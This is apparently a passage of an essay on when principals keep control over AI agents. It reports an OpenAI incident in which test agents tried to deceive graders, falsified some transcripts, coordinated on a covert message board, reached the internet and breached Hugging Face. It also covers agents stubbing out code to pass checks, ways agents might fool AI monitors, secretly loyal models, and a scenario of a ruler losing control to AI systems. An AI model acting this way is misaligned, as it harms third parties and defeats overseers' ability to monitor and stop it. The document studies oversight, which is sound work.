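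According to OpenAI's incident report, the test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has solved, and some of those may be impossible. The agents rarely gave up on them. They looked for ways to cheat, left one another messages on a shared internal service, and got onto the internet. From July 11 to July 13 they broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find material related to the test. An experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent drove most of the attack.

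OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to study how the agents had worked together. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents had used the main message board. These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack.

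Nobody at OpenAI assigned this work. The agent that started the board handed over to a successor with a larger computing budget, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Wijk and colleagues estimate that the successor sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents passed on parts of those assignments. Of 30 agents the researchers picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with the successor.

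OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user of these agents, so it shared control with no outside provider. Its report gives this sequence of events:

| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left one another messages and reached the internet | A team noticed some of this activity |
| June 27 | Probed the internal network | An alert went off, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
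| July 4–6 | Overloaded the shared service | Staff found that agents had taken it over, then rebuilt it |
| July 7–8 | Found new ways to reach the internet and one another | Restarted the tests |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not know |
| July 16–17 | | Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | Broke further into OpenAI's systems | An alert went off, and staff began stopping the tests |
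| July 20 | | Traced the breach to its own agents |

### What OpenAI could have seen

OpenAI kept transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and its report describes the agents as highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the automated graders. But there was far too much material for one person to read. The transcripts were very long, and reading the 70,000 messages and files at ten seconds each would take about 194 hours.

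Somebody could still have learned a lot from a small sample. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by the afternoon of July 11 about 60% of the agents' posts on the board related to the attack. A staff member who picked five of those posts at random would have had a 99% chance of seeing at least one about the attack. The posts were full of abbreviations, so the staff member might not have understood them, but would have had reason to ask about them.

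Nobody did this, partly because the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. OpenAI had AI systems that read its agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but they mostly monitored its own staff's use of coding agents, not research tests like this one. The company could not follow every agent, but that does not fully explain why it missed the attack, because it could have looked at a few of them.

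The transcripts were also not entirely reliable, because some agents tried to falsify them, thinking that an automated scorer would read them. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated were falsified in places, always on a small scale. But OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both claims could be true, since a complete log can still mislead if an agent has disguised what it is doing.

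Even after the attack, the investigators explained it differently. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to copy, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers, but expected the scorer to reject any they hadn't obtained in the intended way. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never implemented that check. If so, hundreds of agents attacked another company to get around a safeguard that did not exist. Even someone who knew exactly how the test worked could not have predicted this without also knowing what the agents mistakenly believed about it.

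Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's account of the breach, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was finding out what it could do and being fairly cautious about it. A monitor that looked only for malice might therefore have missed it.

### When OpenAI could have stopped them

OpenAI's alarms did go off. On June 27 its staff traced suspicious activity to the test and discovered that agents were using the shared service as a message board, but they let the test continue. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes this response. McCubbins and Schwartz, who compared police patrols with fire alarms, were concerned with whether anyone would raise an alarm. In this case, staff investigated an alarm but underestimated the danger.

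Stopping the test on June 27 might not have prevented the breach, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to runs that began after July 7. OpenAI had a better chance to prevent it on July 5, when staff found that agents had taken over the shared service. Staff blocked the route the agents had used and restarted the tests two days later. Within about a day, agents had reached the internet again by another route. OpenAI could have waited to restart the tests until it understood why its agents were doing this. The company accepts that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

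During the attack, the agents took under 13 hours to go from running commands on a single Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. If the freight owner's agents did something similar just after she read her evening summary, they would finish before she read the next one.

OpenAI did not act especially quickly even when it knew something was wrong. On July 19, staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, the agents read 956 of OpenAI's own stored secrets, such as access keys. OpenAI is now developing a tool to halt tests quickly across the company, which suggests it had no good way to do this in July.

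By then the attack on Hugging Face was over. It had wound down after many of the agents' runs finished on July 12, without OpenAI deliberately ending it. Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many runs finished at once.

### What it could not undo

OpenAI deleted the administrator accounts its agents had created, rebuilt the damaged systems and shut down the experimental model. It could not repair the damage to Hugging Face in the same way, because the agents had downloaded four private collections of code and copied many access keys, and the owner of a leaked key can only replace it.

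Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion and started replacing keys to contain it while OpenAI, the agents' principal, was still asking whether its own data was safe and did not know that its agents were involved. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen keys and heard that they no longer worked.

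The delay can be much longer. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that AI companies have disclosed several break-ins by their models, including some at government websites. In one case, a model accessed the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on June 18. Its principal discovered the access in August, and the Australian government received notice on September 10, 12 weeks after the access. Until August, the principal could not have chosen to call the agent off, because it did not know there was a reason to. The government could not act on the information until at least ten days after the discovery.

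### Half a million lines in eleven days

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript software. He wrote it in Zig, a programming language in which it is easy to make mistakes in managing memory, and some of these mistakes caused crashes. Another language, Rust, prevents many of them automatically. Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that translating the program by hand would have taken three engineers about a year.

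Sumner did it in 11 days with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The old program had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. He ran about 50 workflows, typically loops in which one agent did a task, two others reviewed it and another applied the corrections. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at a time, and the job would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's listed prices. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in presenting the project as a success.

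The finished change added just over a million lines. Reading one line a second without a break would have taken Sumner 280 hours, more than the 264 hours in 11 days. He read a lot of the code, comparing it with the original, but he must have accepted much of it without reading it.

The most important check was Bun's existing set of tests. They were written in a third programming language, so Sumner could run the same tests on the old and new versions. On Linux, about 60,000 tests made nearly 1.4 million separate checks. He waited until every test passed on all six types of machine Bun supports. He also confirmed that the tests were running, because agents could otherwise have "passed" them by skipping them.

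Like the uninformed principal in Aghion and Tirole's model, Sumner withheld approval until he had evidence that the work was sound. This worked because he could say exactly what he wanted, which was for the new program to behave like the old one. The freight owner has no list of the 3,000 deals her agent ought to have made today, so she can't test its work this way.

Sumner also watched how the agents worked, and when a fault recurred, he changed their instructions instead of correcting the code himself. When he asked them to get the program to compile (translate into a form the computer can run), some agents replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. Like the agents taking OpenAI's test, they satisfied the check but missed its purpose. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

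Sumner tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. He could also still abandon the project. According to devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust*, he wrote on May 9, when nearly all the tests passed, that there was a "very high chance" he would throw the code out. He accepted it five days later but did not release it to users straight away.

### What the tests missed

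Sumner reports 19 known cases in which the new version broke something that used to work, all of which his team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the agents had put a necessary step inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished programs, so the step ran during testing but not for users.

Another fault came from a temporary value that an agent had put in and nobody had replaced. It cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, too few for some real projects. The tests had not caught the fault, and the agent had noted in a code comment that the value was a stand-in.

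The team kept looking for mistakes after accepting the code. Claude carried out 11 rounds of security review. Another program has fed Bun unusual input 100 billion times, leading to about 15 proposed fixes, which people review. Sumner also says the new version fixes 128 old bugs.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the new version since June 17, and Sumner writes that barely anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026) found evidence of the new version in the copy of Claude Code on his computer. It is a good sign if few users notice any difference when a widely used tool switches to code that nobody fully read. But some faults may take longer to appear, and the count of 19 includes only those found so far.

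### AI systems that monitor other AI systems

Chris Painter warned the Senate that people often can't supervise agents in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor them. Sumner's project and OpenAI's tests both fit that warning. According to Krishnan, Painter also told the September 30 hearing that agents can now complete tasks that would take human experts days, and he asked companies to tell the public more about how well their safeguards work.

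Each of Sumner's reviewing agents was a fresh copy of Claude that saw a proposed change but none of the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong. These reviewers caught serious bugs in code that compiled and looked plausible. Sumner then checked some of their work to see whether they were catching real differences between the old and new code. With reviewers like these, the freight owner could check twenty of their verdicts in an hour and get a fair idea of how they had handled thousands of deals.

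A second reviewer helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each misses one bug in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one bug in a hundred, but if they always miss the same bugs, the second adds nothing. Sumner's reviewers were all copies of the same model, and most of the faults they missed were similar. This suggests they shared some blind spots, although the tests missed those faults too.

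Agents can also try to deceive the monitor. In OpenAI's test, the agents spent days trying to fool the scorer, which was a kind of automated monitor. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, but this may be because they expected a machine to judge them. If so, more capable agents might try to deceive whoever they think is watching. A monitor should therefore work from records that the agents can't alter, and it should check what happened as well as what the agents wrote about it.

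Someone also has to act on the monitor's warnings. Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents and three of them do something dangerous. The monitor catches all three but also raises a false alarm about 1% of the others. Staff would get about 300 alarms, only three of them real, and would need about 150 hours to investigate them at half an hour each. They might start dismissing alarms after a quick look, or the company might use another AI system to sort them, and would then have to check whether that system was reliable.

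OpenAI now aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. This reverses the burden of proof from June, when the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

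OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI made this assessment after studying the attack for a month, which makes the signs easier to recognise. It also does not report how many false alarms the same monitor would have raised.

Even the outside investigators depended on AI. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts and six days at OpenAI, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". They describe this as a limitation of their findings, along with the small fraction of activity missing from their data.

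An AI monitor helps a principal follow what her agents do when she can check the monitor more easily than the original work, using evidence that doesn't come from either system. Sumner's tests gave him such evidence. If the freight owner trusts her monitor only because it reports no problems, she has the same problem with the monitor that she had with the agent. She could add some obviously bad leases to the records and count how many the monitor catches, but this would test only for mistakes she had thought of, and she might not have thought to include a deal for every refrigerated trailer in the region.

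### What the four views make of both cases

On the first view, OpenAI controlled its agents because it was entitled to stop them, as it did when it began ending the tests on July 19. But US agency law also requires that a principal remain able to assess the agent throughout the relationship. From July 8 to July 19, someone reading OpenAI's records could have learned about the attack, but the people in charge did not know where to look. A supporter of the first view has to decide whether that counts as being able to assess the agents. Sumner was able to assess his agents, since he examined their work and changed their instructions throughout.

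On the second view, the agents controlled the breach. They chose the target, divided up the work and carried it out without anyone at OpenAI approving it. Whether OpenAI must pay for the damage is a separate matter. Sumner's agents also made choices he didn't know about, such as a limit on file names, but he decided whether to accept the result. He had much better grounds for his decision than a reviewer who approves a colleague's change without comment because there are too many changes to read.

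The third view also counts Sumner as in control. When he objected to the empty stand-ins, the agents stopped producing them, so their work depended on what he wanted. The breach looks like the opposite case, because Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of those tasks.

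But the agents may have been more responsive than this suggests. After the breach, OpenAI repeated the test using the instructions and surrounding software from its ordinary products, which encourage models to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold. The company might have prevented the breach by making its wishes clearer, although the experiments don't separate the effects of the instructions and the software. Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough when agents share what they learn, because it would still leave seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent started the message board.

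The fourth view is that control passes to an AI system if it has its own goals, the ability to carry them out and some resistance to correction. OpenAI's agents clearly had the ability. OpenAI gave them their basic goal, to pass a test, but did not ask for the methods they used. The agents also showed something like resistance. They set up a new message board within days after OpenAI rebuilt the service, and on July 19 agents in a separate run regained administrator access with material left over from the earlier attack. But these may simply have been new agents solving an old problem. OpenAI could end the runs once it tried, so the breach falls well short of the strict definitions of loss of control.

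Supporters of the four views can agree on the whole timeline and still disagree about the breach, because the timeline doesn't show what would have happened in other circumstances. For the first view, it matters whether staff making a reasonable effort would have noticed the attack. For the third, it matters whether the agents would have stayed within bounds if OpenAI had told them to, and for the fourth, how they would have responded to an attempt to stop them halfway through. Only OpenAI can easily run the experiments that would help answer the last two questions. The port of Bun leaves less to argue about, because Sumner could test the finished program without following how the agents wrote it, and could still have thrown it away if it failed.

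## Whether a principal who cannot recall an agent controls what follows

Jarred Sumner could have thrown away his agents' work even after they had finished it. Some principals have only control at launch, which is the power to choose what to start and whether to start it. They lack continuing control, which is the power to alter what they started, including by recalling an agent in time to change the outcome.

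Suppose an officer fires a missile at an empty bridge and cannot redirect or destroy it in flight. It hits the bridge eight minutes later. She had no continuing control during those eight minutes, but few people would deny that she controlled whether the bridge was destroyed, because she settled that when she fired. But if a bus drives onto the bridge in the seventh minute, she didn't settle that its passengers would die, and she would have called off the strike if she could.

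Suppose a soldier buries a landmine on a track in the last month of a war, and a farmer steps on it twelve years later. The soldier controlled whether there would be a mine on the track, but neither he nor anyone else controlled who would step on it. The mine didn't control that either, since it goes off under anyone heavy enough.

One remedy is to limit how long the agent or weapon stays active. Under a 1996 United Nations protocol, armies may scatter anti-personnel mines from aircraft or artillery only if at least 90% of them will destroy themselves within 30 days. The army still can't recall the mines and has to consider who might use the track next month, but it has much less need to consider who might use it in twelve years. The freight owner could similarly give her agent authority that expires every midnight unless she renews it.

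### Giving up control on purpose

People sometimes give up continuing control deliberately, and trust law has rules for this. A settlor hands property to a trustee, who must manage it for somebody's benefit. Suppose a settlor puts a warehouse in trust and tells the trustee to lease it and pay the rent to her son. If the trust is revocable, she can change the terms or take the warehouse back. If it is irrevocable, the trustee must keep paying her son even if she falls out with him and orders the payments to stop.

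A settlor who puts a warehouse in an irrevocable trust has legally given up control of it, even though every payment the trust makes follows from terms she wrote. Under US estate tax law, the warehouse would count as part of her estate if she could still revoke the trust when she died, but usually not if she had given up all power over the warehouse and all benefit from it.

An agent that cannot be recalled is an awkward case for the view that control lies with whoever may instruct and dismiss it. The *Restatement* requires a principal to keep the power to terminate throughout the relationship, so an owner who launched an agent she could never recall would resemble the settlor of a trust more than a principal.

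But the settlor leaves a person in charge. The trustee owes duties to her son, and a court can remove the trustee or, in some circumstances, change the trust's terms. Programmers can arrange for software to run without anyone in that position.

### Programs that nobody can switch off

The closest legal precedent in software is probably a case about Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency has come from. Its core is a set of smart contracts, which are programs that are stored on a blockchain (a public record of transactions maintained by many independent computers) and run automatically when someone uses them. A user might deposit 100 Ether, a cryptocurrency, into a pool shared with many other users, receive a password, and later withdraw 100 Ether to a different account. Outsiders then find it hard to tell which deposit the withdrawal came from.

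The developers uploaded the programs in 2019 and could at first change the pools. In 2020 they gave up this power in a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants, and since then nobody has been able to alter, delete or switch off the pools. North Korean hackers used the service to launder stolen money. In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, and six users sued.

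The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the users on November 26, 2024. The main statute allows the president to block "property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Don Willett (2024) reasoned that property must be ownable, and that owning something requires at least some dominion over it. Nobody had dominion over the pools, because nobody could change them or keep anyone else from using them. The pools kept running despite the sanctions, and even the North Koreans could still withdraw their money.

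The lower court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which offers a snack to anyone who puts in a coin. Willett answered that a vending machine has an owner who can restock it, unplug it or destroy it. The developers could not shut down the pools, even to keep North Korea out. He therefore held that the programs were not contracts, despite their name, because a user had no other party to contract with.

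The developers once had complete control over the pools and chose to make them permanent. The judges cared about whether anyone could still do anything about the pools, so they did not treat this history as lasting ownership.

The ruling is narrow because it interprets one word in a 1977 statute. The judges did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity", whether it had an "interest" in the pools, or who was responsible for the laundering. They also did not suggest that control had passed to the software. Nobody controls the pool, but it pays out only when somebody enters a password, so each user controls where her own money goes.

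The law firm BCLP also notes in *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* that many organisations that run such networks keep some control over them, in which case the court's reasoning would seem not to apply. Tornado Cash itself had other programs that its developers could disconnect, including a register of middlemen who paid users' transaction fees.

The decision also gives developers a reason to remove the off switch from their programs. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* points out that developers who keep the ability to upgrade their programs may expose those programs to sanctions. The same ability would let developers repair a mistake.

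### The prosecution of Roman Storm

Giving up control of a program does not necessarily protect its developer from prosecution. In 2023 federal prosecutors in New York charged Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers, with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of the unlicensed-business conspiracy but could not agree on the other two charges, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*.

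The Treasury lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash in 2025, but in March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry Storm that October on the laundering and sanctions charges. Storm had already asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him on all counts, arguing that the evidence was legally insufficient. She heard both sides in April but did not rule at the hearing, as Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports.

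Storm's lawyers say that he merely wrote open-source software and did not control the service after its launch, according to Asianet Newsable's *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet*. This is convincing about the pools, which he could not have closed to anyone after 2020, but less convincing about the rest of the business. At the April hearing, his lawyers argued that his work to update and maintain the service was lawful, while prosecutors argued that this work had helped money launderers and that he had profited from them. The sanctions charge concerns his alleged operation of the service after August 2022. By then the pools had been running by themselves for about two years, so the charge presumably depends on the parts of the service he could still change or stop supporting.

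The verdict doesn't show that the jurors thought Storm controlled the pools, because a conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, and a person can agree to help with something he has no power to stop. The law firm Steptoe writes in *DOJ Trims Charges in Tornado Cash Case* that it is also unsettled whether a developer can "transmit" users' money if the service never holds it. But Failla had refused to dismiss the case on that ground, and the Fifth Circuit's view of the pools does not bind her court.

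The two cases are compatible because a judge can find that nobody controls a program today and still ask what its developers knew when they launched it and what they kept doing for it.

### How far ahead a launcher can see

Tornado Cash's developers couldn't predict who would use a pool, but they could predict what it would do with a valid password, because it follows fixed rules that anyone can read. An owner who launches an AI agent she can't recall has a harder task, because she also has to predict what the agent will do.

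Suppose the freight owner can predict each step of her agent's work with probability 0.99, and the steps are independent. The probability that she predicts all n steps is then 0.99ⁿ.

| Number of steps | Probability that she predicts them all |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 69 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 0.007 |

If each deal is one step and the agent closes 3,000 a day, it closes 69 in about 33 minutes, and by then it has more likely than not done something she didn't expect. To have a 90% chance of predicting all 500 steps, she would have to predict each one correctly with probability 0.9998.

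The steps of real work are seldom independent. Suppose the agent does what she expects on 99 days out of 100, and nothing she expects on the remaining day. She can still predict each step with probability 0.99, but now she can also predict a whole day with probability 0.99, however many steps it contains. Her forecast is useless on the remaining day, though, and that may be the day of a trailer shortage. If the agent signs a lease she didn't foresee, she will probably also predict its next steps less well, because they depend on that lease.

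A principal who cannot recall an agent controls only what she could foresee and chose at the launch, as the officer controlled the fate of the bridge. Nothing that follows would have happened without the launch, but causing something is different from settling which of several results comes about. Parents, for example, are among the causes of their grandchildren's marriages, but they don't control whom their grandchildren marry. The principal may still be to blame for taking the risk.

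### Predicting the result without the steps

Many principals don't care which steps an agent takes. Someone who sets a strong chess program against a beginner has no idea what its twentieth move will be, but can be almost certain that it will win. If the freight owner can be equally certain that her customers will get their fish, she controls that result from the moment she launches the agent, even though she can't predict which carriers it will use.

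This objection holds when the agent corrects its mistakes. The chess program re-evaluates the board after each move, so an early surprise need not affect who wins. Suppose each of 500 steps has a 1% chance of going wrong, but the agent notices and repairs 99 out of 100 mistakes. Then only one step in 10,000 does lasting damage. The chance of finishing without lasting damage is about 95%, compared with less than 1% if the agent repaired nothing.

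However, an agent can repair only what somebody can undo. It can plan a new route when a road closes, but it can't take back a year's lease once the leasing firm has accepted it. The owner can be least confident of the result when the agent's mistakes are permanent, which is also when she would most want to recall the agent.

She also has to care about nothing except the result she has predicted. Unlike a chess program, an AI agent can run up bills or hurt bystanders while pursuing that result. OpenAI could have predicted that its agents would try hard to pass the test, but that prediction would have done little to protect Hugging Face.

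Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation* distinguishes checking an outcome afterwards from monitoring the process that leads to it. It recommends monitoring the process when a task is long or critical, or when the method matters as much as the outcome. A principal who can't recall her agent could monitor the process but be unable to act on what she saw. She would have to think of the unacceptable methods and rule them out before launching the agent.

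Finally, a forecast of the result needs some basis. For the chess program, that basis is its record of winning under the same rules. If an agent has delivered on time through five ordinary years, its owner has good reason to expect the same next month, but much less reason to expect it during the first serious shortage.

### Stopping, undoing and paying to stop

An agent that nobody can stop is different from an action that nobody can undo, though people may call both irreversible. Nobody can stop the Tornado Cash pools, but an unstoppable program that only drafted emails would do little harm as long as nobody sent them. Conversely, the freight owner can stop her agent in a second, but this won't cancel the leases it signed overnight.

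If the danger is that nobody can stop the agent, the remedy is to keep a way of stopping it or to give it a budget or a time limit. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests that after a security incident, people should be able to revoke a malicious agent's credentials and freeze its smart contracts. This is possible only if somebody has kept the power to do it, and nobody could have frozen the pools in *Van Loon*.

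An off switch helps against an irreversible action only if someone uses it beforehand. *Intelligent AI Delegation* defines a task's reversibility as the degree to which people can undo its effects. Drafting an email and flagging a database entry are reversible, while sending the email, deleting the database and making a financial trade are not. If an agent fails at a reversible task, the system might automatically give the task to another agent. Failure at an irreversible and critical task should lead to an immediate stop or a call to a human.

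The paper also proposes "liability firebreaks", points in a chain of agents at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or halt and ask the human principal for new authority. An AI agent owns nothing, so a company would have to cover any liability the agent accepted. The principal gains more control from the option of halting, and from the paper's rule that agents must get explicit confirmation before doing anything irreversible. At each confirmation, the principal has to predict only the steps until the next one. If the freight agent stopped for approval every 20 steps, its owner would have about an 82% chance of predicting each stretch, compared with less than 1% for all 500 steps. She would gain little if she approved every request without reading it, and the paper warns that people who get too many requests tend to do that.

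Reversibility also depends on when someone tries to undo the action. A leasing firm might let the owner cancel within an hour and hold her to the contract after that. If she reads the agent's summary in the evening, she will have missed the deadline for most of that day's leases. She could tell the agent to sign only leases she can cancel until noon the next day, which would give her time to find out about them.

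Sometimes a principal can recall an agent but would lose too much by doing so. *Intelligent AI Delegation* mentions the work wasted when a principal switches agents halfway through a task, and allows for penalties when users withdraw. Suppose that stopping the freight agent immediately would strand 100 loaded trucks at a cost of $3,000 each, or $300,000 in total. The agent is making bad deals that cost its owner $10,000 a day, and she needs ten days to replace it without stranding the trucks. Leaving it running until then would cost her only $100,000, so she accepts ten more days of bad deals.

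Unlike the officer with the missile, the freight owner still has continuing control. A captain who would lose his cargo by turning back is still in command of his ship, and he would turn back if the ship caught fire. The freight owner would likewise stop the agent if it began leasing trailers by the thousand. But her control now covers only matters worth more to her than the $300,000 it would cost to stop, and the agent decides the smaller ones.

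Unlike a missile's flight, this cost is something she can reduce. She could arrange a backup agent in advance, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests, or keep two dispatchers who know the routes. If that cut the cost of stopping to $50,000, she would no longer put up with ten days of bad deals. But the cost can grow after the launch, as the company comes to depend on the agent.

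## Where control passes from the principal to the AI system

The freight company comes to depend on its agent gradually, so no single day marks the point at which stopping it would do the owner too much harm. For self-driving cars, British lawmakers have tried to fix a handover point in advance, through the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which determines when the person in the car is responsible for how it drives and when someone else is. Most of the scheme has yet to be implemented, and CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation.

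### A law that fixes the handover

Under the Act, a car travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no one is monitoring the car or its surroundings and ready to intervene at once. If someone watches the road with her hands near the wheel, the car isn't travelling autonomously, even if she never touches anything. She resembles Pettit's cowboy, who has virtual control over a herd because he is ready to ride out.

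The "user-in-charge" is a person who sits where she could control the car but isn't controlling it, while an authorised self-driving feature is on. UK Parliament gave her immunity from offences that arise from the way the car drives, such as jumping a red light. According to Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability*, the main responsibility falls on the "authorised self-driving entity", the organisation that must ensure the car remains fit to drive itself. Her immunity doesn't cover her own condition or qualifications, so she could still commit an offence by being drunk.

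When the car needs her to drive, it issues a "transition demand" for her to take control by the end of a set period. The government must set requirements aimed at making the demand noticeable and the period long enough for her to prepare. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime, alert her again when the period ends, and handle the situation safely if she does nothing.

| Phase | What controls the car's motion | Who answers for the way it drives |
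|---|---|---|
| She is driving | She does | She does |
| The self-driving feature is on | The equipment | Mainly the self-driving entity |
| The transition period is running | The equipment | Mainly the self-driving entity |
| The period has ended and she hasn't taken over | The equipment | She may, unless the car fails to cope safely |
| She has taken over | She does | She does, except for what the car had already set in motion, provided she drives carefully |

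In the fourth phase, she may be held responsible for how the car drives itself. The law treats her as a driver who behaved as she did, for instance by reading a magazine while the car drove on, but not as one who steered. This presumably gives her a reason to stop reading.

The scheme can work because the task is narrow. "Control" in the Act means control of the car's motion and doesn't include the passenger's choice of destination. Each authorisation names the places and circumstances in which the car can drive itself. A signal marks the handover, and the person who receives it already knows how to drive. If she doesn't respond, the car can probably pull over.

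The freight agent has no equivalent to most of this. Nobody listed when it should hand the work back, so when trailers ran short, it went on buying. Its owner could add a signal by having it wake her before any lease above $50,000, which would have helped on the night of the leases. But she could not handle 3,000 deals a day herself, and the agent can't safely stop work while a hundred loaded trucks are waiting for routes.

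Parliament also chose where to draw its line. A person's attention returns to the road gradually, but her immunity ends at a fixed moment. A fixed moment is useful in a law because everyone can know in advance who will answer for what, but we can't use it to work out where control passes when nobody has chosen a line.

### A ruler who hands over his government in five stages

Suppose the ruler of a grain-exporting country brings AI systems into his government. He wants to sell as much grain as possible after a good harvest and keep it at home after a poor one.

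At the first stage, the systems advise him. They forecast the harvest and recommend how much to sell. He also listens to his ministers, makes a decision and has officials carry it out.

At the second stage, the systems draft orders and carry them out once he approves. He approves 240 orders in an eight-hour day, which gives him two minutes for each.

At the third stage, they sell grain without asking him. He reads their reports afterwards, but he also has a harbour master count the ships and inspectors weigh the grain left in the silos. When the figures don't match, he orders a change and can see that it happens.

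By the fourth stage, the harbour master and the inspectors have retired and nobody has replaced them. AI systems run the harbour, the power grid, the payroll and the police, and everything the ruler knows about his country comes from these systems. He could still send technicians to cut the power to the data centres, but hospitals would stop working, wages would stop being paid, and the state would collapse.

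At the fifth stage, the harvest is poor and he orders exports to stop. From his window he can see the grain ships still leaving, and they keep leaving after he repeats the order.

| | 1. They advise | 2. They act on his approval | 3. They act alone, but he can check | 4. He can't check them or afford to switch them off | 5. His orders have no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| His right of control | Full | Full | Full | Intact on paper | On paper only |
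| Real authority | Mostly his | Shared | Mostly theirs | Theirs | No longer his |
| Responsiveness to him | High | High | High, as far as he can check | Unknown | None |
| His power of recall | Easy | Easy | Available at some cost | Only by destroying the state | None that works |
| First view: the right to instruct and dismiss | Ruler | Ruler | Ruler | Ruler on paper, but doubtful if he must be able to assess them | Not the ruler, unless a bare title is enough |
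| Second view: whoever decides | Ruler | Ruler, if he studies the orders | AI systems | AI systems | Whoever keeps the ships sailing |
| Third view: the principal whose wishes they follow | Ruler | Ruler | Ruler | Ruler, if they still follow his wishes | Not the ruler |
| Fourth view: past some point, the AI system | Ruler | Ruler | Ruler | Depends on what they would do if he tried to take power back | AI systems, if the aim is theirs |

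The four views agree about the first stage, unless the systems leave out options or manipulate what the ruler wants. At the second stage, someone who holds the second view would ask what the ruler does with his two minutes.

By the third stage, that view differs from the others, because the systems now choose which grain to sell and to whom. The disagreement is fairly mild, though, since a supporter of any of the views could accept that the systems control individual sales and the ruler controls the policy.

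At the fifth stage, hardly anyone would say that the ruler controls the grain, since it leaves against his orders. He would still control it only if a title were enough for control. It is less clear who does control it. The systems may have an aim of their own, or a fault may have cut the palace off from the harbour, in which case perhaps nobody is in control.

The systems may also be obeying someone else. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls an AI model secretly loyal if it advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. The paper reports that people can already train simple secret loyalties into openly available models, and that auditors who see only a model's behavior can miss them. If the grain systems secretly obey an executive at the company that built them, the ruler has lost control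 to another person.

### Why the fourth stage is the hardest

The fourth stage has two versions, which the ruler cannot tell apart from his palace. In one, the systems carry out every order and report truthfully. In the other, they sell as much grain as they like and tell him whatever keeps him content. In both versions, when he orders exports to stop, he reads that they have stopped.

On the third view, he is in control in the first version but not in the second. On the second view, the systems make the decisions in both. Supporters of the first view can point out that he is entitled to dismiss the systems in both versions, but US agency law requires a principal to be able to assess his agents, and he can't do that in either. On the fourth view, it matters what the systems would do if he tried to take power back, and he doesn't dare to try.

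By this stage the ruler has lost both independent information and a way to stop the systems without much harm. He could cope better with losing only one. Inspectors could tell him whether the systems obeyed his orders, even if he couldn't switch them off. Without inspectors, if a week's shutdown did little harm, he could stop the systems and send people to look in the silos.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how dependence alone can weaken control. An organisation may keep legal authority over an AI system and physical access to the machines, but find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative to the system. Sienicki and Sienicki think we should ask whether people could reverse the delegation in practice, rather than whether they have a nominal right to.

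They list six things that affect whether people can intervene:

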